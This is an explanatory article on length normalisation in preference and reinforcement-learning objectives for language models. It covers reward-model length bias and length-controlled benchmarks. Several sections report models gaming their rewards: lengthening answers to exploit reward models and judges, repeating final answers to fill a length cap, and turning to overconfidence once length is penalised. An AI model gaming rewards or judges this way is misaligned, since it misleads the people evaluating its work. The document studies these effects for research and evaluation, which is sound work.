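# Length normalisation in preference and reinforcement-learning objectives for language models

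## Summing and averaging over tokens: the basic quantities

Length normalisation is the practice of dividing a quantity summed over the tokens of a text by some measure of the text's length. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces one at a time, usually a word or a piece of one, and the length of a response is its number of tokens. Length normalisation matters in the later stages of training, when developers take a model that can already continue text and adjust it so that its answers suit users or solve problems. People or programs mostly judge whole responses at this stage, but the model computes one number per token. The training objective, which is the formula that training tries to raise or lower, must therefore combine these numbers into one. A developer can add them up, average them within each response, average them over a whole batch of responses, or divide the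 total by a constant. The choice changes about one line of code, but it affects how much a long response counts relative to a short one, and so it can push a model towards long or short answers regardless of their quality.

### How a response gets its probability

Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One entry in the vocabulary is a special token that ends the response. As Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability of the whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

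$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to handle comfortably, so in practice everyone takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sequence log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the sequence's tokens. The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so each further token lowers the sum. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that the sum never stays level, because the function that produces the probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly 1.

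Suppose that, of two responses to the same prompt, response A has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and response B has 200 tokens with an average of −0.8. (With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to a typical probability per token of about 0.37 and 0.45.) The sums are −50 for A and −160 for B, so A ranks first by sum. The model is $e^{110}$ times as likely to write exactly A as to write exactly B. B ranks first by average. At an average of −0.8 per token, a response has a higher sum than A only if it has 62 tokens or fewer.

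Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The sum gives the probability of one exact text. There are vastly more possible texts of 200 tokens than of 50, so any particular long text usually has a tiny probability, even when the model would readily write something of that length. The average measures how predictable the text was per token. Neither measures quality, and a response that repeats the same phrase over and over can have a high average.

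Machine translation researchers encountered this problem well before the current dispute. Their systems chose among candidate translations by log-probability, using beam search, which keeps only the few best partial translations at each step. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explained that, without a correction for length, such a search favours short results on average. Its correction, together with a penalty for leaving parts of the source sentence uncovered, raised an English–French system's score from 30.3 to 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The simplest correction divides the log-probability by the number of words. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes this as looking for the sentence with the highest average log-probability per word.

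Stahlberg and Byrne showed how strongly summing token log-probabilities can favour short outputs. They built an exact search that finds the most probable translation under the model and ran it on 2,169 English–German test sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for ordinary beam search, which had produced decent translations partly because it failed to find the model's top-scoring ones. On the 48.3% of the test set used to compare exact search with and without length normalisation, the unnormalised translations were about a quarter too short and scored 27.2 BLEU. Dividing the score by length brought them to roughly the right length and raised BLEU to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne called length normalisation a heuristic with no justification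 from probability theory.

The translation results apply only partly to training. Search selects a text without changing the model. Training changes the model, so what matters is how strongly each token's probability is pushed up or down.

### Learning from pairs, learning from scores

Preference training learns from pairs of responses to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. Human raters usually make the choice, though another model can do it. The older method first fits a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the version that OpenAI used, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, labellers rank typically four to nine responses per prompt, and every ranking then breaks down into pairs. The fitting assumes that the probability of raters preferring the chosen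 response $y_w$ to the rejected one $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model's score in the same formula with one computed from the trained model's own log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts standard DPO, which uses the sum over a response's tokens, with length-normalised versions such as SimPO, which use the average.

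DPO measures the trained model's log-probabilities against those of a reference model, which is frozen and is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Other methods also use a reference model to keep the trained model from drifting too far, but they do so through a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the score, where $\beta$ is a chosen coefficient, so that a slightly better score does not make up for a large drift from the reference.

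The KL penalty also depends on response length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains a model to stay close to a teacher model, shows that a KL penalty summed over tokens equals the response's length times the mean penalty per token. With a fixed $\beta$, the penalty's effective strength therefore grows with length. If responses A and B had the same mean penalty per token, B's total penalty would be four times A's.

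Reinforcement learning uses scored responses and doesn't need preference pairs. The model being trained generates the responses, and an update raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. The scores may come from a reward model, or they may be verifiable rewards, which a program assigns, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the expected reward rises. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of tokens.) Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive it in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. They start from the expected reward, in which each possible response counts in proportion to its probability. Nobody can add up all possible responses, and the plain derivative of that sum is not an average that sampling could estimate. The identity $\nabla \pi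 = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ fixes this by turning the derivative into an average over responses that the model actually samples. Written for a single response with one reward $R$ at the end, the result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi$ the model's probability. The formula has one term per token, and the same reward multiplies every one of them.

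Most methods replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than a baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. Shen and colleagues define the advantage at each step as the expected return after a given choice minus the average return from the same position. GRPO, a widely used method, needs less computation because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If two responses out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling.

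With a verifiable reward, there is one such number per response, and the program copies it to every token. A wrong answer of 200 tokens therefore contributes 200 terms that push token probabilities down, while one of 50 tokens contributes 50. The divisor determines how much this difference in length affects the update.

### One sum, several divisors

Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss of token $t$ in response $i$. In reinforcement learning this is, roughly, minus the advantage times the token's log-probability. Then all the rules under dispute have the form

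$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

for $N$ responses of lengths $T_1$ to $T_N$. They differ only in the divisor $D_i$. (Preference training has the same inner sum, with or without a division by length, but compares two such sums instead of adding them.) Lambert lists three options for reinforcement learning: the response's own length, the total number of tokens in the batch, and a fixed maximum length. Applied to a batch that holds only responses A and B, with 1,000 tokens as the fixed maximum, they give these weights:

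| Rule | Divisor | Weight of each token in A | Weight of each token in B | Share of total weight, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | N × own length | 1/100 | 1/400 | 50% and 50% |
| Token mean | all tokens in the batch | 1/250 | 1/250 | 20% and 80% |
| Constant divisor | N × 1,000 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 20% and 80% |

The token mean and the constant divisor split the weight in the same proportions here, but only the token mean makes a token's weight depend on the total number of tokens in the batch. If B had 950 tokens, the token mean would reduce the weight of each token in A from 1/250 to 1/1,000, even though A had not changed. The constant divisor would keep it at 1/2,000.

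The plain sum does not divide by length. It differs from the sum with a constant divisor only by a fixed factor, which a developer can offset by changing the size of the training steps. This explains why sources appear to disagree about Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO. Lambert describes it as dividing by a fixed maximum length, while Wang, Ramnath and colleagues class it among methods without length normalisation.

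Papers use different names for these averages. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, calls the per-response mean "sequence-level" and the token mean "token-level". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, call them "seq-mean-token-mean" and "token-mean". Method names are even less reliable. Most descriptions of GRPO use the per-response mean, but *ARLArena* writes its GRPO baseline with the token mean and treats the per-response mean as a variant. It also studies agents that act over many turns and splits each interaction into single turns, so "length" in its formulas means the length of a turn.

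The training program may not compute the formula as written. Large batches often do not fit in memory, so programs process them in small portions and add up the gradients. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long responses. Readers can therefore learn little from a result reported for "GRPO" or "token-level loss" unless they know what the program divided by.

### Three places where length can enter

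A trained model may write longer answers for reasons unrelated to the divisor. Lambert writes that longer responses have repeatedly correlated with human preference, and a reward model trained on raters' choices can learn to score longer responses higher. Training on that reward can lengthen answers under any of the divisors above. Verifiable rewards remove much of the reward's dependence on length, but not all of it, because developers usually cap the number of tokens a model may generate. A response that hits the cap before stating its final answer gets no credit, even if it was on the right track.

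The second place is the arithmetic of the objective, the sums and divisors described above, and the dispute over length normalisation is mainly about this. The direction of the effect is not obvious. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues write that dividing by a response's own length can bias a model towards shorter responses, but later, when presenting Dr. GRPO, they write that the same division inflates length. The two statements can be reconciled because the division scales a positive advantage for good responses and a negative one for bad responses.

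Length can also affect how a model is evaluated after training. Many chat benchmarks ask a language model to pick the better of two answers, and these judges can favour the longer one. According to Lambert, length bias became so common among models trained on preferences that two of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added a correction for it.

The reward and the judge confound comparisons between summing and averaging. Suppose a team replaces the sum with the average in preference training, and the new model writes longer answers and wins more comparisons. Averaging may have improved the answers. It may also have let the model learn more of a preference for length that was already in the data, which a judge with a similar bias would then reward. The win rate alone cannot distinguish these effects.

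Lambert prints answers from two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, one trained only on example answers and the other trained further with a length-controlled form of DPO. Asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the second version gives similar information at greater length, with more headings and lists. Including length control in the objective was evidently not enough to keep this answer short, but this is only one prompt, and the comparison does not show what the answer would have been under plain DPO.

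Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. DAPO, the method best known for the token mean, made four changes to GRPO at once, according to the survey. One changed the divisor, and another added a penalty on overlong responses to the reward. DAPO's advantage over GRPO therefore cannot by itself count as evidence for the token mean. Testing the token mean requires runs in which only the divisor changes.

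## Length exploitation when the reward itself favours long responses

Suppose a reward model gives response B, with 200 tokens, a score of 2 and response A, with 50 tokens, a score of 1. In a group of these two, the mean is 1.5, so B has an advantage of +0.5 and A has one of −0.5. Training then makes B's tokens more likely and A's less likely whichever normalisation divisor the objective uses, because every divisor is positive and so changes the size of each token's update but not its direction. The model therefore keeps learning to write long responses while they score higher.

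One view is that verbosity comes mainly from the reward and that no choice of divisor can fix it. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed only the reward and measured the effect on response length.

### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are weak by today's standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, ranked by user votes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses written by a language model, which was prompted to make one response in each pair worse. For each dataset, they fitted a reward model and trained against it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change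 the model. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The reward also rose, possibly because the longer answers were better. To find out how much of the gain depended on length, they sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They then averaged the reward gain within each bucket, weighting each bucket by its number of responses. This average excludes any gain that came only from responses moving into longer buckets. On WebGPT 2% of the original gain remained, on RLCD 27% and on Stack 53%.

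The WebGPT and Stack figures are uncertain because the responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, and the shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. They suggest that Stack's share was higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the length cap, so there was little to gain by writing more.

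They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content altogether:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{T}{L} - 1\right|$$

$T$ is the response's length and $L$ is the target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives the win rates that language-model judges assigned against the model from before PPO, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
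|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, so whatever the reward models had learned beyond length added almost nothing in these comparisons. The judges' length bias does not explain the whole result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the model before reinforcement learning gave longer text than training on the length-only reward but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and padding, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers. Some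 of the added length may therefore have been useful.

### How a reward model learns to favour length

In the preference data for these reward models, the chosen response was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Suppose a reward model's only input were which response was longer. Under the logistic formula that converts score gaps into preference probabilities, it would fit the RLCD data best by scoring the longer response higher by $\ln(0.631/0.369)$, or about 0.54.

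The imbalance does not fully explain the link between score and length, however. WebGPT had the mildest imbalance, yet its reward model had the strongest link. Among responses to the same prompt, the linear correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model's training by recording, over several passes through the data, how far the model scored each chosen response above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about which answer was better. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs that fit the rule "longer is better".

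If the length bias comes from the preference data, fixing the data should help, and sometimes it did. One method discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the 203 it started from. The judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model ranked only 52.6% of held-out pairs correctly, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Another method added artificial pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question. It lowered the correlation on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, but the trained models still wrote longer answers than before training.

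Changes to the reinforcement-learning stage were less successful. Singhal and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length and dropped responses above a length limit. In several runs, the length penalty or the limit stopped the model from learning. In every run where the model did learn, responses were still longer at the end of training than at the start, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. DPO also lengthened responses on the same data.

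The most direct evidence that the reward causes longer responses is a smaller test in their appendix. They trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, which makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO did not lengthen responses with this reward, although it had doubled the length of WebGPT answers with a reward that favoured long ones. These experiments show that the reward can increase length by itself, but because none of them changed the divisor, they cannot rule out that the divisor also contributes.

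### Two ways to take length out of the reward

One remedy changes how the reward model learns. A reward model normally ends in a single linear layer, or head, which turns the network's internal features into a score. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two heads on the same features, one for quality, $r_Q$, and one for length, $r_L$. The training loss is the sum of three losses.

The first is the usual ranking loss, applied to the sum of the heads:

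$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) - r_Q(y_l) - r_L(y_l)\big)$$

The second uses the correlation $\rho$ between each head's scores and the lengths $T$ in a batch:

$$|\rho(r_Q, T)| - \rho(r_L, T)$$

The second loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output is perfectly correlated with it. The third loss pushes the two heads' weights towards orthogonality, so that the heads use different features. A quality head with all-zero weights would trivially satisfy both of these losses, so the method also fixes the size of the weights.

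The sum must still reproduce the raters' choices, including any preference for long answers, but the length head can now account for that preference. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning and trains on $r_Q$ alone.

On 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, the quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with response length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. A GPT-4 judge rated models trained with PPO on the quality head above models trained on an ordinary reward that gave responses of similar length, even when the ordinary training also used a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight students who rated answers from models matched for average length also preferred those from the models trained on the quality head.

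The quality head picked the better answer 82.4% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 45.4% of the time, which is below chance, when it was the shorter one. The ordinary reward model picked the better answer 39.3% of the time when it was the shorter one. A near-zero correlation between reward and length across a batch evidently does not guarantee that the head will score two answers to the same prompt without length bias.

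The other remedy leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in characters. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored responses. At each length, the fit gives most weight to responses of similar length, and it is repeated several times with less weight on responses far from the curve. The calibrated reward is a response's score minus the curve's value at that response's length. The procedure took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

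After Huang and colleagues calibrated the scores of 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. They also used calibrated scores to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO. Compared with DPO on the original scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 for Gemma 2 9B. This metric estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Only the choice of pairs changed, not the DPO formula, so the improvement is consistent with the view that length exploitation can come from the reward.

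The correction treats any trend in the scores with length as bias, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers are better on average, subtracting the curve also removes some of the quality signal.

### Why a correction can fail once the reward selects responses

Developers usually check a correction to the reward on a fixed set of responses, but training uses the corrected reward to choose among responses that the model generates itself. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction can pass the check and still fail during training.

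Subtracting a length trend fitted across prompts can make a reward favour short answers within each prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a fact and gets answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 1 and 2. Another asks for an essay and gets answers of 500 and 600 tokens, with scores of 7 and 8. Within each prompt, the answer with 100 more tokens scores one point higher. A straight line fitted to all four responses rises by about 1.5 points per 100 tokens, because the essays are longer and also score higher than the factual answers. Subtracting this line removes the correlation between length and score in the pooled data, but leaves the shorter answer to each prompt about half a point ahead. GRPO and similar methods compare only responses to the same prompt, so they would then push towards short answers.

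Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they retested the calibration on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. This shows what a reward favours without any training. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, which were larger than before for the same four models.

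For the selected answers, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. After allowing for noise, Lamparth and colleagues count two clear failures that would have looked like successes from the pooled correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a model that is no longer rewarded for length learns to exploit something else the reward favours. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, with four runs at each of three strengths. The average response fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model must write out the answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence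 stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the model gaining reward through overconfidence instead of length. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning or caveats that helped accuracy, and the headline results do not separate the two explanations.

Their mathematical result is more general. They construct four cases that share the same reward, correction and fixed test set and differ only in the reference model. Every score computed on the test set is identical in all four, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. After training, though, one case is a clean success, one improves while shifting the bias to another feature, one shifts the bias without improving, and one overcorrects. Telling the cases apart requires responses from the trained model. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none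 with enough reported evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias instead of moving it.

### A leftover bias can shorten responses or lengthen them

The rewards discussed so far mostly favoured long responses, but in *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used one that favoured short ones. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict from a partial response how likely the final answer is to be correct. They trained such a critic on maths problems, froze it and used its score for each response as the only reward for a model with 4 billion parameters. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic's score fell as length rose, with a correlation of −0.43.

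Their correction measures how the score changes with length separately among correct and wrong responses, then averages the two trends. It doesn't assume that quality is unrelated to length, so subtracting the resulting curve preserves score differences that arise because long responses were more often wrong. They then trained four models that differed only in how much of this curve was subtracted. One model used none of it, two used it up to a certain length and held it constant beyond that, and one used all of it. They measured the strength of each correction as its typical spread within a group of eight responses, divided by the score gap between correct and wrong responses.

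| Debiasing strength | Change in response length | Training steps | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The model learned to write shorter responses without the correction and longer ones with the full correction. By the end of the strongest run, 97% of training responses reached the cap of 5,120 tokens. They contained their final answer 68 times on average, up from about twice at the start. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition where the starting model scored 21.2%, that run reached the highest accuracy of the four but finished with the lowest.

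The full correction probably lengthened responses because a single curve cannot suit both correct and wrong responses. Li and colleagues found that, after a similar curve was subtracted, longer correct responses still scored lower than shorter ones, while longer wrong responses now scored higher.

All four runs used the token mean, so the divisor cannot explain the differences between them. Replacing the critic's baseline with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, made almost no difference to length, with responses growing by 33.4% at the full correction. The experiment covers one small model, one subject and one run per setting, and the runs had different lengths, so the exact percentages mean little, though the change of direction is more reliable.

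Converting the corrected score into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it did keep length steady. Once a response has passed the threshold, changing its length to raise the score further does not increase the reward. With this rule and an even stronger correction, length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. The threshold was not enough by itself, since responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps in one run that used a threshold without the correction.

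A verifiable reward for correctness is also yes-or-no, with no term for length. If the reward were the whole explanation, length should hold steady unless longer reasoning produces more correct answers. It did when Li and colleagues trained with PPO on verified answers. Under GRPO, however, responses can lengthen even with this reward, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues attribute in their survey to dividing by each response's own length. A reward model's preference for long answers cannot explain that growth, because no reward model is used.

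## Measuring quality with length held fixed

A program can check whether a maths answer is correct regardless of how long the reasoning is. Most requests to a chat model have no answer key, so researchers comparing training objectives usually ask a judge, either a person or another language model, which of two answers is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed baseline model's.

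A raw win rate mixes the quality of the answers with any preference the judge has for longer ones. Collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect but does not separate the two. Replacing a language-model judge with human judges does not help either if people also favour longer answers.

### How strongly judges favour length

The simplest test changes the length of a model's answers without changing the model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ran this test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo is both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Asking it to answer with as much detail as possible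 raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information lowered it to 22.9%. Without special instructions, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7%, below Mixtral 8x7B's 18.3%, but the request for detail raised Claude 2.1's score to 24.4%.

A request for detail also changes what an answer contains, so these results do not prove that the judge rewards length itself. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from content in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. When they pasted three copies of each GPT-4 answer in a row, which added length but no information, its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage won more often, and they contained more information by an entropy measure. The GPT-4 judge therefore favoured answers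 with more information, which are usually longer, rather than responding to length alone.

A developer can exploit this without any training. Hu and colleagues used a prompt to request detailed, relevant and logical answers, and it raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2% and Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%.

People also prefer longer answers. In a human study by Hu and colleagues, raters chose GPT-4's detailed answers over the baseline answers 61.6% of the time, but chose its concise answers only 10.8% of the time. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval originally had no correction for length because human raters had shown similar biases. This became a problem when developers used the benchmark as a public leaderboard, where systems could exploit the judge's preference for length further than human raters would probably have tolerated.

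### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

To estimate a model's win rate at the baseline's length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and then remove the part due to length. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{T_m - T_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

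where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the reward-model formula.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. It is the same for all 805 instructions.

In the length term, $T_m$ and $T_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small differences and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two becomes 0.96, and three becomes 0.995. The regression therefore assumes that extra length matters less as the gap grows. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much the verdicts on this model's answers depend on length.

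The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Each instruction has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ values determine how much that difficulty affects a particular model. Dubois and colleagues include the term mainly to make the other estimates more precise.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" first fits a regression to all the models on the leaderboard together to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. It then keeps these difficulties fixed and fits the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the scores of older ones. To get the corrected score, it sets the length term to zero, computes the predicted probability of a win for every instruction and averages these probabilities.

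Suppose a model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its model and instruction terms are both 0, and its length coefficient is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.61)$, or about 65%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, so the model's whole lead came from length. Because tanh stays below 1, even much longer answers could not raise this model's raw win rate above $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%.

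A better model might have a model term of 0.3 and answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. With the same length coefficient, its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.3 - 0.61)$, or 42%, and its corrected win rate is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%. It ranks far behind the verbose model before the correction and ahead of it afterward.

The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 57% into 43%. Dividing a win rate by length would generally break both properties.

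The correction removed much of the effect of the prompts for concise and detailed answers, as these win rates from Dubois and colleagues show:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
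| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The effect nearly disappeared for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the verbose prompt than with the concise one, either because the regression missed part of the length effect or because the detailed answers were better.

Reducing sensitivity to length is of little use if it makes the scores less accurate, so Dubois and colleagues compared the scores with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the corrected one. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it is likely but not certain. Arena votes also reflect people's own preference for length, so they are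 an imperfect standard for a metric meant to exclude it.

The models that lost the most places were mainly open models trained on human preferences. One Mistral model, tuned with DPO and sampled 16 times per prompt, gave answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It dropped eight places as its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The length-controlled score has since become a common measure in papers on preference objectives, and it is part of the evidence for SimPO.

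### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, applies the same idea to votes by people. It ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives every model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that the chance of a win depends on the difference in strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, added terms for style:

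$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\right)$$

Each $z_k$ measures how the two answers differ in one of four style features, which are length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates each weight $w_k$ together with the strengths, but the ranking uses only the strengths.

To compute the length feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then rescales the result so that it can compare the weights of different features. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these two gaps alike.

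Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so part of the apparent preference for lists seems to have been a preference for length.

The correction moved several models a long way in the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
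|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for length raised Claude 3 Opus only two places in the ranking, while correcting for markdown raised it eight. A benchmark that corrects only for length would not have removed most of the model's disadvantage.

Style control has since become part of the main ranking. *Chatbot Arena*, from the tracking site LLM Reference, lists it as the default view of the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026. Style control also changed the order at the top. In a copy of the early 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a preview of xAI's Grok 3 shares first place in the raw ranking and comes third with style control. Scale AI uses a similar correction. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a September 2025 ranking, also based on users'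 choices, that controls for response length, markdown and loading time.

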